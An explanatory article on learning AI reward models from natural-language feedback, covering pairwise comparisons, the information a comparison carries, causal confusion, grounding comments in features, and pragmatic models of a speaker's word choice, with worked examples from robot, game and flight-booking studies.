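# Learning reward models from natural-language feedback

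## What a comparison tells a reward model and what an explanation can add

A reward model is a learned function that takes something an AI system has done, such as an answer to a question or a robot's movement, and returns a number meant to reflect how much people want it. Developers use the number as a training signal in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and shifts towards those that score well. Most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator sees two outputs and marks the better one without giving a reason. In a smaller line of research, researchers try to learn the same function from what people say about an output, whether praise, a correction, a description of what they want or the reason for a choice. How much the words could add depends on how much the choice alone reveals.

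### Training on comparisons

Reward models are for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A hand-written score would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and with a rough one the robot could learn to score well without producing scrambled eggs. People can still recognise a good result, but having them score every attempt would be impractical, because training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So the researchers had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and trained a neural network to predict their judgements for the rest. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. The researchers refitted the network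 as answers came in, while the agent continued training against the network's current scores.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language models. They added a linear layer to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn its internal representation of a text into one score. Labellers picked the best of four texts. In early trials, people asked to score texts directly could not give consistent fine-grained numbers. Later projects had labellers compare pairs instead, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. The datasets also grew, and Meta used a million comparisons for the reward model behind Llama 2, according to Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*.

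Lambert and colleagues also point out the approach's assumptions, in particular that one scale can measure all of a person's preferences and that those preferences don't change. Using explanations doesn't remove these assumptions, since explanations are also reduced to a single number.

To get from choices to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the chance that a person prefers A is

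P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become likely. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

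loss = −ln P(the output that the annotator chose).

Suppose the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers A is σ(1), or about 0.73. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap by more. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same figures. Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, which is one reason Christiano and colleagues normalize their rewards to a mean of zero.

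They also assume that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. If an annotator misclicks on a pair whose rewards differ by 10, this assumption lowers the loss from 10 to about 3. Some of the noise is genuine disagreement. On four-way choices, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### At most one bit

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the information that an answer gives about a person's reward as a difference:

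information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward).

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. H(answer) is how unsure the learner is about what the person will choose, and the subtracted term is how unsure the person is when choosing. With two options, H(answer) cannot exceed one bit and the subtracted term cannot be negative, so the difference is at most one bit.

Real comparisons usually yield less than one bit. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot working out how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 would halve the possibilities if the person could answer reliably, but nobody can tell those speeds apart, so the answer is close to a coin toss and carries almost no information. It follows from a derivation in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (2019)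 that an evenly split question yields 1 − h(p) bits, where p is the chance of a wrong answer and h(p) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. An annotator who errs one time in ten supplies 0.53 bits. For a pair whose rewards differ by 1, the error rate under the Bradley–Terry model is 27%, and the yield drops to 0.16 bits.

Other answer formats can carry more information than a choice between two outputs. A choice among four outputs can carry two bits. In Ye and colleagues' study, annotators marked whether the winner was slightly better, better or significantly better. With two possible winners, that makes six possible answers, which can carry about 2.6 bits. These formats still don't record the reason for the choice, and the extra bits don't necessarily help to recover it.

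### The red box and the blue box

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison, the large box happens to be red and the small one blue, and the annotator picks the large red box, so size and colour explain the choices equally well. A reward model can fit this data perfectly using colour alone, and then favour a small red box over a large blue one.

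The arithmetic is easiest to see with a linear reward, a form that much of the research on language feedback assumes:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ (phi) is a list of features, which are measurable properties of an output or a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions an agent goes through). The weights w express how much the person cares about each feature. The learner can compute φ but has to infer w.

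For the boxes, let φ₁ be 1 if the box is large and 0 if it is small, and let φ₂ be 1 if it is red and 0 if it is blue. The large red box then earns w₁ + w₂ and the small blue box earns 0. Three quite different sets of weights predict the annotator's choices equally well:

| Weights (size, colour) | Chance of preferring large red to small blue | Chance of preferring large blue to small red |
| --- | --- | --- |
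| (3, 0) | 95% | 95% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 95% | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 95% | 5% |

A thousand more comparisons of the same two boxes, or a finer rating scale, would let us estimate the sum w₁ + w₂ very precisely but not how it is split between size and colour.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) makes the same point geometrically. If a person who makes no mistakes prefers A to B, then w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0, which places w on one side of a plane through the origin. The two outputs determine the plane's orientation. All three rows of the table lie on the correct side, and another comparison rules out more candidates only if its plane has a different orientation. Even if the plane were placed so that the average of the remaining candidates pointed exactly along the true w, half of all directions would still be possible.

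Showing the annotator a large blue box next to a small red one can separate the effect of size from that of color. Such pairs are easy to construct when there are two known features, and the query-selection method of Bıyık and colleagues searches for similarly informative ones. They are much harder to find when the reward model is a neural network that takes camera images as input, because nobody has listed the features and the dataset may contain no pair that separates them. The model may then rely on a coincidental feature, a problem researchers call causal confusion.

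A rationale, that is, a stated reason for a preference, bears directly on the split. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people pairs of simulated drives and asked which they preferred and also which feature was most responsible. They assume that the chance of naming feature i is proportional to

exp(β · wᵢ · |φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)|),

so that people tend to name something they care about and on which the two outputs differ. The constant β sets how reliable people are. With β = 1, a person with weights (3, 0) names size 95% of the time, and a person with weights (0, 3) does so 5% of the time. Hearing "size" once therefore shifts the odds between those two candidates from even to about twenty to one. No number of further choices between the same two boxes would have shifted them at all.

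Basu and colleagues used seven driving features, so the answer to their extra question can add up to 2.8 bits to the comparison's one. The extra question may also help people answer the comparisons more reliably. In a small pilot, their estimated reliability was 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it. Part of that difference may come from the choice of pairs, because the algorithm favoured drives that differed on only a few features. Naming a feature also gives much less information than stating its weight, since a person with weights (2, 1) would also say "size" 73% of the time.

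### Where the words go

People usually explain themselves in ordinary language rather than by choosing from a list of seven features. Methods that accept ordinary language differ mainly in how they use it.

Words can be evidence about the reward even without a comparison. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, treat a teacher's chat message as an observation and use Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over w. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, do the same for flight booking and also use the choice of wording as evidence. If a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have identified the same one, the choice indicates that the airline matters. In the robot experiments of Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative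 Language Feedback*, the user watches one trajectory instead of two and says something like "move farther from the stove". The user could have mentioned speed or height, so the remark suggests that moving farther from the stove is the most important improvement.

Words can also supplement a comparison label. Along with the usual choice, Hwang and colleagues collect a short free-text reason, such as that the robot picks up the large box. The choice identifies the better output, and the reason indicates which feature accounts for the preference. The trained model doesn't need reasons to score new trajectories.

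If a reward model takes explanations as input, it still needs them after training. Ye and colleagues had a language model write a critique of each output, describing its strengths and faults. They appended the critique to the output and trained the reward model on the combined text. The comparison loss keeps its form, with r(output) replaced by r(output + critique). Every new output then needs a critique before the model can score it, and the score depends on the quality of that critique.

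Finally, the words can be a target that the scorer learns to write. A generative reward model is a language model that produces its own critique and then a verdict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, contrast it with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which compresses all the weighted features into one score and learns from labels with no record of which feature decided. They factor the generative model's output as

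P(critique, verdict) = P(critique) × P(verdict, given the critique),

with every term also conditional on the prompt and the two outputs. Training commonly rewards only a correct verdict. Since there are just two verdicts to choose from, a model can often be right for a bad reason, which is the red-box problem over again in written form. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward critiques that resemble human ones. Human critiques are expensive, though. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, work with a training set in which only 12,000 of 60,000 pairs have one.

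### From words to numbers

Whichever role language plays, "because it is large" cannot change w₁ until something connects "large" to the size of the box. This step, called grounding, links words to the features, actions or parts of an output they refer to. Sumers and colleagues show how much grounding varies from one remark to the next. "Good job" refers to whatever the robot has just done, so it credits every feature of that behaviour. "You should have gone to the living room" refers to an action the robot did not take, and "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names a feature directly. If someone says "Good job" after the robot picks up the large red box, the remark credits both size and colour, so it is still unclear which one mattered.

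Yang and colleagues call reward learning from comments "doomed" without some prior information about how comments relate to behaviour. They get this information from a separate dataset of trajectory pairs, each with a description of how the two differ. The descriptions need not reflect anyone's preferences. Basu and colleagues avoid the problem by offering a fixed list of features. Other methods rely on associations that a language model has already learned from text. A wrong link between words and features is worse than none. If the learner took "large" to refer to colour, the same twenty-to-one update would favour the wrong weights.

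Grounding is also part of the reason why the length of a comment is a poor guide to its value. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a designer with a true reward r*, who sends a message of k bits from which the learner constructs its own reward r̂. If r̂ depends on r* only through the message, then

k ≥ I(r*; r̂),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that r̂ carries about r*. Length is therefore only an upper limit. A speaker can spend words on things that have no bearing on the reward, and a learner with poor grounding can fail to extract what is there.

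A message can take far more bits to store than it conveys about the reward. "Good job" takes 64 bits as plain text, but if the only alternative was "Bad job", it carries at most one bit about the reward, the same as a comparison. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, a customer's reward consisted of eight weights with five possible values each, so 18.6 bits are enough to specify it. One player used more than 200 characters, or over 1,600 bits, to say they wouldn't fly JetBlue, disliked American and preferred Delta if affordable, with few layovers. Lin and colleagues note that even messages like this leave the trade-offs between features ambiguous, and we can't tell from this one how much more the customer would pay to avoid a stop.

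## Parsing a comment into a sentiment and the features it is about

The most direct way to ground a comment is to work out how favourable it is and which features it is about. Researchers who mine customer reviews call this aspect-based sentiment analysis. Given a restaurant review that praises the pasta and complains about the waiter, the analysis should return (food, positive) and (service, negative). Sumers and colleagues applied this idea to reward learning. They turn a remark's sentiment into a number and its subject into a list of features, then fit the reward weights w that best explain the sentiment in terms of the features.

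The researchers tested the method in a game, where they could set the true weights. One player, the learner, has eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. An object's colour determines whether it gains or loses points, and its shape determines how many. Only the second player, the teacher, can see the values. After each round the teacher can send any number of freely worded chat messages. Each of the four corners holds five objects, and the learner has time to reach only one corner, which leaves 124 possible collections to choose from. The researchers recruited 208 people online, forming 104 pairs that played ten rounds each.

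### From a chat message to numbers

The program splits each message at punctuation marks and treats every piece as a separate remark. It scores each one's sentiment with VADER, a rule-based tool for social media posts that returns a number from −1 to 1. Sumers and colleagues multiply this number by 30, a factor they picked by trying several values.

To find the subject of a remark, the program first sorts it into one of three forms, which come from research on how human teachers give feedback. Evaluative remarks judge what the learner has just done, imperative ones name something it should have done instead, and descriptive ones name features outright. These are some of the teachers' remarks and how the method breaks them down:

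| Remark | Form | What it is about | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Keep it up excellent" | evaluative | the objects just collected | +17 |
| "Not a good move" | evaluative | the objects just collected | −10 |
| "Top left would have been better" | imperative | the objects in the top left corner | +17 |
| "The light-blue squares are high valued" | descriptive | blue squares | +13 |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | descriptive | yellow | −16 |

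A small classifier, which the researchers trained on 685 hand-labelled remarks, does the sorting. It reached an F1 score of 86 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds.) The remaining steps use pattern matching. One list of synonyms maps "magenta", "purple" and "violet" to pink, and another set of patterns picks out the corners. The result is a vector f with one entry per feature. The program scales f so that its entries add up to 1, which keeps praise for five objects from counting more than a remark about one.

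### Updating the weights

The learner assumes that

sentiment ~ N(f·w, σ²),

meaning that the sentiment equals the average weight of the features the remark is about, plus some normally distributed noise. Before the first message, each weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 25, which puts it between −10 and 10 with about 95% probability. The noise variance σ² is 0.5, another value that the researchers chose by search. Under these assumptions Bayes' rule has an exact solution:

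new mean = old mean + K · (sentiment − f·old mean), where K = Σf / (f·Σf + σ²).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the learner is about each weight and how its errors about different weights are linked.

For example, the comment "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13. Only one entry of f is non-zero, so K is 25/25.5, or 0.98, and the weight for blue squares moves from 0 to about 12.7. Its variance falls from 25 to 0.49, so one comment leaves little uncertainty about the weight.

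Suppose the learner collects two kinds of object in equal numbers and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which has a sentiment of +17. Each kind has an entry of ½ in f, so f·Σf is 12.5 and K is 12.5/13 for each. Both weights move to about 16.3. The variance of their sum falls from 50 to 1.9, but the variance of their difference stays at 50. Weights of 30 and 3 would account for the praise just as well, which is the same problem as in the "Good job" example with the large red box.

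The same formula also gives odd results, because praise for one kind of object can leave the learner preferring the other. Suppose the teacher follows the earlier praise by calling the first kind of object "high valued", at +13. The weight of the first kind then falls to 13.1 and that of the second rises to 19.3, because the learner still has to account for the earlier +17. This happens because VADER measures how strongly someone words a remark, and the model treats that as a measurement of reward. "Excellent" is stronger than "high valued", but people choose strong words for all sorts of reasons. A noise variance of 0.5 implies that the wording is accurate to within a point or so, which seems far too confident to me for chat messages, even if it worked best in this game.

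A more basic problem with using a reply's sentiment without working out its subject is that the sentiment may not concern the behavior being trained. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) trained reward models on recorded conversations between young children and their caregivers. Each model learned to predict one property of the adult's reply from the child's utterance alone. For affective feedback, that property was approval and warmth, as scored by an emotion classifier. The researchers then used each reward model to fine-tune small language models that had learned from child-directed speech. Rewarding utterances that tend to draw a warm reply made the models' sentences less grammatical, by 3 to 4 percentage points, apparently because warmth is feedback about something other than grammar. Rewarding utterances that are less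 likely to draw a clarification request such as "huh?" made the sentences more grammatical, and so did rewarding utterances whose sentence structure adults tend to reuse.

### What teachers leave unsaid

Teachers in the game often typed just "pink circles" or "top left". A person reads this as a recommendation. VADER finds no sentiment in it and returns 0, which the learner would take as strong evidence that pink circles are worth nothing. So Sumers and colleagues built a second, "pragmatic" version of the learner, after the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers tend to be brief and relevant. It has two additions to the "literal" one:

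- If a remark has neutral sentiment, the learner assumes +15.
- After each update, the learner makes a second one with a sentiment of −30 for all the features that the remark did not concern. The assumption is that teachers mention what matters, so the weights of things they never mention should drift downwards.

Both are rules of thumb with hand-tuned numbers. A full probabilistic model of the speaker would derive such inferences from how people choose their words.

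The researchers also trained a neural network that does not use a sentiment score, a list of synonyms or the three forms. It averages learned vectors for the words of a message, appends the feature counts of the learner's behaviour, and passes the result through one hidden layer to produce nine weights, one for each combination of colour and shape. The training data came from 388 rounds of the human game, each of which the researchers turned into 36 by swapping colours and shapes in both the messages and the objects. The network learns by comparing its output with the teacher's true weights. Nobody has these weights outside a game, so the approach requires first collecting conversations in which researchers have assigned people their preferences.

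### How well the parsers learned

To test the three learners, Sumers and colleagues recruited another 148 people as teachers and paired each with one of them. They also replayed messages from the earlier human pairs. In a further test, they drew remarks at random from the whole collection and tried the learners on 100 new levels. Scores are percentages of the best possible result:

| Learner | Live teachers | Replayed messages | Random descriptive remarks, new levels |
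| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – | – |

The pragmatic learner came close to human learners, even though the humans had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Adding two rules of thumb about what people leave out helped more here than replacing the parser with a network, although 388 rounds is very little training data by current standards.

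Among the human pairs, 63% of rounds contained evaluative feedback, 34% descriptive and 6% imperative, with some rounds containing more than one form. Descriptive feedback was the most useful to the pragmatic learner, which scored 58.2 with only descriptive remarks, 50.4 with only evaluative ones and 31.7 with only imperative ones. Teachers seem to have some sense of this, since they mostly described features in the early rounds and switched to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, the teachers went back to describing features.

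The network learned to link feature names to rewards and to interpret praise and criticism in light of the learner's behaviour, but it misread comments that criticised a named feature, such as "yellow is bad". Teachers rarely wrote such comments, but the error is serious for a reward model because it should interpret warnings about particular features correctly.

Sumers and colleagues compared their parsers with one another and with people, but not with a learner that received pairwise comparisons. The scores therefore show that a program can recover preferences from free chat in a small world, but they don't show that chat is a better source of preferences than choices. Comments about this world are unusually easy to parse because it contains only three colours, three shapes and four corners.

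### Explanations as small programs

A comment can contain more structure than a sentiment and a list of features. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) parsed explanations into short programs. They trained classifiers rather than reward models, but the problem is much the same, because a yes-or-no label, like a comparison, carries at most one bit. In one of their tasks, annotators decide whether a sentence implies that two people are married and say why. One annotator answered yes because "her husband" appears within three words of the second person's name. The parser turns this explanation into a labelling function, which returns "yes" for any sentence that fits the description and abstains on the rest.

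The parser is crude. It has about 200 hand-written rule templates, skips words it doesn't know and returns every reading it can find, of which only 10% to 23% are correct. Most of the work happens afterwards:

1. A first filter throws out any function that gives the wrong label to the very example it came from. For instance, the parser can read "right before" as "to the right of", and the original sentence usually exposes the mistake.
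2. Further filters remove functions that label everything the same way or duplicate one another. Among the survivors, 84% to 89% are correct readings.
3. The remaining functions label thousands of new sentences. A statistical model estimates how accurate each function is from how often it conflicts with the others, and combines their votes.
4. An ordinary classifier trains on the resulting labels. It can pick up useful cues that no annotator mentioned.

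With 30 explanations, the classifiers reached the following F1 scores:

| Task | 30 explanations | 30 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are these two people married? | 50.1 | 15.5 | between 3,000 and 10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 42.3 | 32.1 | slightly over 1,000 |
| Does this kinase (an enzyme) act on this protein? | 47.3 | 39.3 | slightly over 150 |

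Hancock and colleagues summarise this as training 5 to 100 times faster, but they are comparing the number of explanations with the number of labels. Thirty explanations took as long to collect as 60 labels, so the gain in annotators' time is about half as large, or roughly 2.5 times on the protein task. The explanations for the disease task were English translations of labelling functions that earlier researchers had written in Python. Training on plain labels also works better than training on explanations once there are enough labels, and 300 were enough on the protein task.

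Replacing the parser's output with perfect, hand-made readings raised the average F1 only from 46.6 to 46.8, while removing the filters lowered it to 31.2. Checking a reading against the example mattered far more than parsing the comment correctly. Some wrong readings were more accurate than the intended ones. For example, one annotator said that "husband" comes right before the first person's name. A function that checked for this was 13.6% accurate, while one that looked for the word before the second person's name was 66.2% accurate.

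Later work replaced the hand-written grammar. For example, *Teach me how to Label* (2021) writes the labelling functions with text-to-text transformers, which are neural networks that map one string of text to another. The filtering idea doesn't depend on the parser. It also suits comments on a comparison between outputs, because the choice is known and a reading of the comment that favours the rejected output is probably wrong. Praise given without a comparison, as in the shape-collecting game, can't be checked this way.

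### Comments attached to a comparison

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), a method developed for robots, starts from ordinary comparisons. A person watches two clips, picks one and can add a sentence explaining why. GPT-4 receives the sentence and a list of features, which in the main experiment were distance to the goal, distance to people and speed. For each feature the person seems to mention, GPT-4 returns a sentiment (positive or negative) and a magnitude (high or low). If someone preferred a clip because the robot kept away from people and moved slowly, the output should be "distance to human, positive, high" and "speed, positive, low".

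The next step connects these labels to a moment in the clip. For "speed, positive, low", the program searches the preferred clip for the stretch where the robot is slowest and marks it as a positive highlight. A complaint produces a negative highlight. The reward model then trains on

loss = comparison loss − α₊ · r(positive highlights) + α₋ · r(negative highlights),

where r is the predicted reward over the highlighted stretch and the constants α₊ and α₋ set how much the highlights count. (The published equations have these two signs the other way round, which contradicts the stated aim of raising the reward of positive highlights.) This lets people criticise the clip they prefer. Someone can choose clip B and still object that the robot came needlessly close to a group of people, whereas a bare comparison would give credit to everything in B.

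A highlight still doesn't isolate the feature the comment was about. When a comment praises only the robot's slowness, the model learns that the slowest stretch was good. If the robot was also next to a wall at the time, the model attributes some of the praise to being near the wall.

Holk and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a star without bothering three people in its way. Two groups of 20 online participants each supplied 400 preferences. One group could also explain its choices, and did so in 61% of the cases where it had a preference. The robot trained with explanations settled at a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 without them. Both groups answered the same number of questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the explanations were worth the time they took to type.

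In two standard simulated control tasks, PREDILECT learned faster from 200 comparisons than the baseline did from 400. I would put less weight on this result because a program played the teacher and named the relevant feature directly, so there was no language to parse. It named forward speed for a running robot and distance to the target for a reaching arm. These are also the main terms of the true rewards, so naming them revealed most of what the reward model had to learn.

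The researchers also checked GPT-4's readings against a human labeller's. It got the feature right 86% of the time, the sentiment 77% and the magnitude 80%. These figures are all multiples of 1/35, so the sample may have been quite small. In 11.5% of the cases where GPT-4 reported a feature, the person had not mentioned that feature. Missing a feature does little harm because the reward model still learns from the comparison itself, but an invented feature trains it on a reason nobody gave. Many of the errors were consistent with the prompt's general description of the robot's task, which suggests that GPT-4 was filling in what a typical person would want.

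Speed was the hardest feature to interpret. Two participants wrote that the robot had moved at a slower pace. GPT-4 turned one comment into "speed, positive, low" and the other into "speed, negative, high". Both readings train the reward model to favour slow movement, but the first rewards the slowest part of the clip and the second penalises the fastest.

### Who supplies the features

Because Holk and colleagues used GPT-4, they didn't need the synonym lists or the trained classifier of the shape game. They still had to choose the features and write code to measure each one. If someone had preferred a clip because the robot didn't block the doorway, their comment would not have matched any feature.

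Review mining also still relies on people to choose the categories, but systems now identify sentiment about those categories fairly well. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, tested systems on German restaurant reviews with five preset categories, such as food and service. A language model that saw 50 examples in its prompt and a smaller one fine-tuned on expert labels both reached an F1 of about 86, compared with 78 for an older type of classifier. When the systems also had to mark the exact words that named the subject, the best score was 71. People find this hard too, and the two experts' annotations matched at only 72. Fine-tuning still helps with such compound tasks. Šmíd, Přibáň and Král (2025), in *LLaMA-Based Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, found that open models did poorly with few or no examples, but that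 a fine-tuned one beat the previous best systems on all four tasks.

The closest modern relative of the regression in the shape game also keeps a fixed list. In QuickLAP, by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, a driver corrects a semi-autonomous car by turning the wheel and says something at the same time, such as "Stay away from the cones!" A language model picks out the relevant features from a list of up to six. For each it proposes a shift μ in the weight and states how confident it is. The weight then changes by

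(μ + σ²·Δφ) / (1 + σ²/v),

where Δφ is how much the driver's correction changed the feature, v is the prior variance of the weight, and σ² is a noise variance that shrinks as the model's confidence grows. If Δφ is 0, v is 25 and σ² is 0.5, the weight moves by 98% of μ, exactly the factor in the blue-squares example. But if the driver only says "Be careful", the model can report low confidence. With σ² at 25, the comment moves the weight by half of μ, and the steering correction counts for more. Features that the model considers irrelevant get a tiny v and hardly move.

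That fixes the overconfidence of the earlier method, provided the language model's confidence is roughly right. In a simulated road with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08, compared with 0.59 for a learner that used only the steering. In a study with 15 drivers, the combination also beat a version that updated from language alone, although that version still told the language model what the correction had changed. Performance dropped when the researchers withheld this information, so the model was relying on what the person was reacting to as well as on the sentence itself.

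A language model can also work from raw measurements instead of designed features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot arm from demonstrations paired with instructions. The scene is described by 19 numbers, such as the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. These positions must be supplied as inputs, but nobody has to define a feature such as "distance to the laptop". Given "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks the numbers that matter, and training penalises the reward model if its output changes when the others do. If the instruction is just "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to guess what the demonstrator was avoiding. The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-conditioned methods.

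The last step is to let the language model write the features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues had a language model propose features that were missing from the robot's list, alternating this with fitting the reward to demonstrations. This method only adds features, so the list fills up with ones that are too narrow or no longer relevant. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which can also broaden and remove features. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronic devices, and removes an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The language model writes the code that computes each new feature.

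In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX achieved between 0.91 and 1.00 of the possible reward, and the add-only method achieved between 0.59 and 1.00. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once achieved between 0.64 and 0.99, so dividing the rewrite into separate edits seems to matter. Twelve people also typed their own corrections for a simulated robot arm, and they rated FLEX above the add-only method for understanding what they meant. However, the experimenters told them which preferences to teach, and chose sensible ones such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

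As of late 2026, a designer no longer has to anticipate every feature, at least for a robot moving solid objects around a table. Some manual work remains because FLEX assumes that each object comes with a description of its properties. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense to decide what a correction is about, which fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. GPT-4 showed a similar bias in PREDILECT, where its mistakes leaned towards the robot's official goal. These parsers are most likely to replace unusual preferences with normal ones, even though a robot most needs to be told about the unusual ones.

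FLEX also uses comments differently from the shape game, where the features were fixed and the comments supplied the weights. In FLEX, the comments supply the features, and the weights come entirely from demonstrations. If someone says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the laptop is already on the list of features, and FLEX does not use what "even further" implies about its weight.

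## Inferring preferences from a speaker's choice of words

When a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" and that flight is also the most expensive one, the choice of flight alone doesn't show whether the customer wants the airline or the high price. The wording suggests the airline, because the customer could have requested the same flight by saying "the expensive flight." The customer's preference on price is still unclear, since they may prefer cheap flights but have paid extra to fly JetBlue.

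Pragmatic inference means working out what speakers want from why they chose certain words over others. The methods below model how speakers choose their words, whereas the shape-collecting game relied on two hand-tuned rules.

### Some of the cookies

The usual starting point is the Rational Speech Acts framework, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It has three parts:

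1. A literal listener rules out every state of the world x in which the utterance u is false, and keeps the rest.
2. A speaker who knows x chooses u with a probability proportional to exp(β · U(u, x)). U measures how well the words serve the speaker's purpose. It is usually the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the true state.
3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker: P(x | u) ∝ P(u | x) · P(x).

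Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, illustrate the framework with Alice, who announces that she ate some of the cookies. If there were three cookies, "some" is literally true whether she ate one, two or three, so a literal listener gives "all three" a probability of 1/3. With β = 1, an Alice who ate all three would say "all" with probability 0.75 and "some" with probability 0.25. If she ate one or two, only "some" is true, so she would say it with probability 1. The pragmatic listener therefore gives "all three" a probability of 0.25 / (1 + 1 + 0.25), or 11%.

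According to *PragReST* (2026), these models all compare what the speaker said with what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else. To learn a reward this way, the listener infers the speaker's preferences instead of the number of cookies. Yang and colleagues build a related comparison into a training loss, using comments that the user did not make.

### A speaker with two aims

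In most work on the framework, the speaker only wants the listener to pick out the right object. Lin and colleagues add a second aim, which is to reveal the speaker's preferences. Customers who will deal with the same assistant again have a reason to do this, because they won't have to explain what they like next time.

Let θ (theta) be the customer's reward weights, M the set of flights on offer, ξ (xi) a particular flight and u the customer's words. The customer has some flight in mind, with probability p(ξ | θ, M). Lin and colleagues assume that the words then come from a mixture:

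p(u | ξ, θ, M) = α · p(u | ξ, M) + (1 − α) · p(u | θ).

The first term covers words that the customer chose to identify the flight, and the second covers words that describe the preferences and would fit any set of flights. The listener doesn't know which flight the customer has in mind, so it averages over all of them. The second term doesn't depend on ξ and the probabilities of the flights add up to 1, so that term comes through unchanged:

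p(u | θ, M) = α · p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · p_reward(u | θ),

where p_action is the sum over ξ of p(u | ξ, M) · p(ξ | θ, M). Bayes' rule then gives p(θ | u, M) ∝ p(u | θ, M) · p(θ), and the result serves as the prior for the next round. Lin and colleagues call α the speaker's nearsightedness, because a speaker with a high α cares mostly about getting the right flight now.

Suppose there are only two possible customers, one who cares only about flying JetBlue and one who cares only about taking an expensive flight. Each can say either "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight". Assume that customers who are describing their preferences name the thing they care about 90% of the time.

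If the JetBlue flight is also the expensive one, both customers want it and both phrases identify it, so p_action is 0.5 in every case. With α = 0.5, the customer who cares about the airline says "the JetBlue flight" with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. The other customer says it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. A listener who started with even odds and hears this phrase is therefore 70% sure that the speaker cares about the airline.

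Now suppose that the JetBlue flight is cheap and a Delta flight is expensive. Only the airline lover wants the JetBlue flight, so p_action is 1 for that customer and 0 for the other. The table gives the listener's confidence that it is dealing with the airline lover after hearing "the JetBlue flight", starting from even odds each time:

| What the listener assumes about the speaker | JetBlue flight is the expensive one | JetBlue flight is the cheap one |
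| --- | --- | --- |
| Only identifies the flight (α = 1) | 50% | 100% |
| Does both (α = 0.5) | 70% | 95% |
| Only describes preferences (α = 0) | 90% | 90% |

The first listener learns nothing when the two explanations coincide. The third pays no attention to which flights were on offer.

### The flight-booking game

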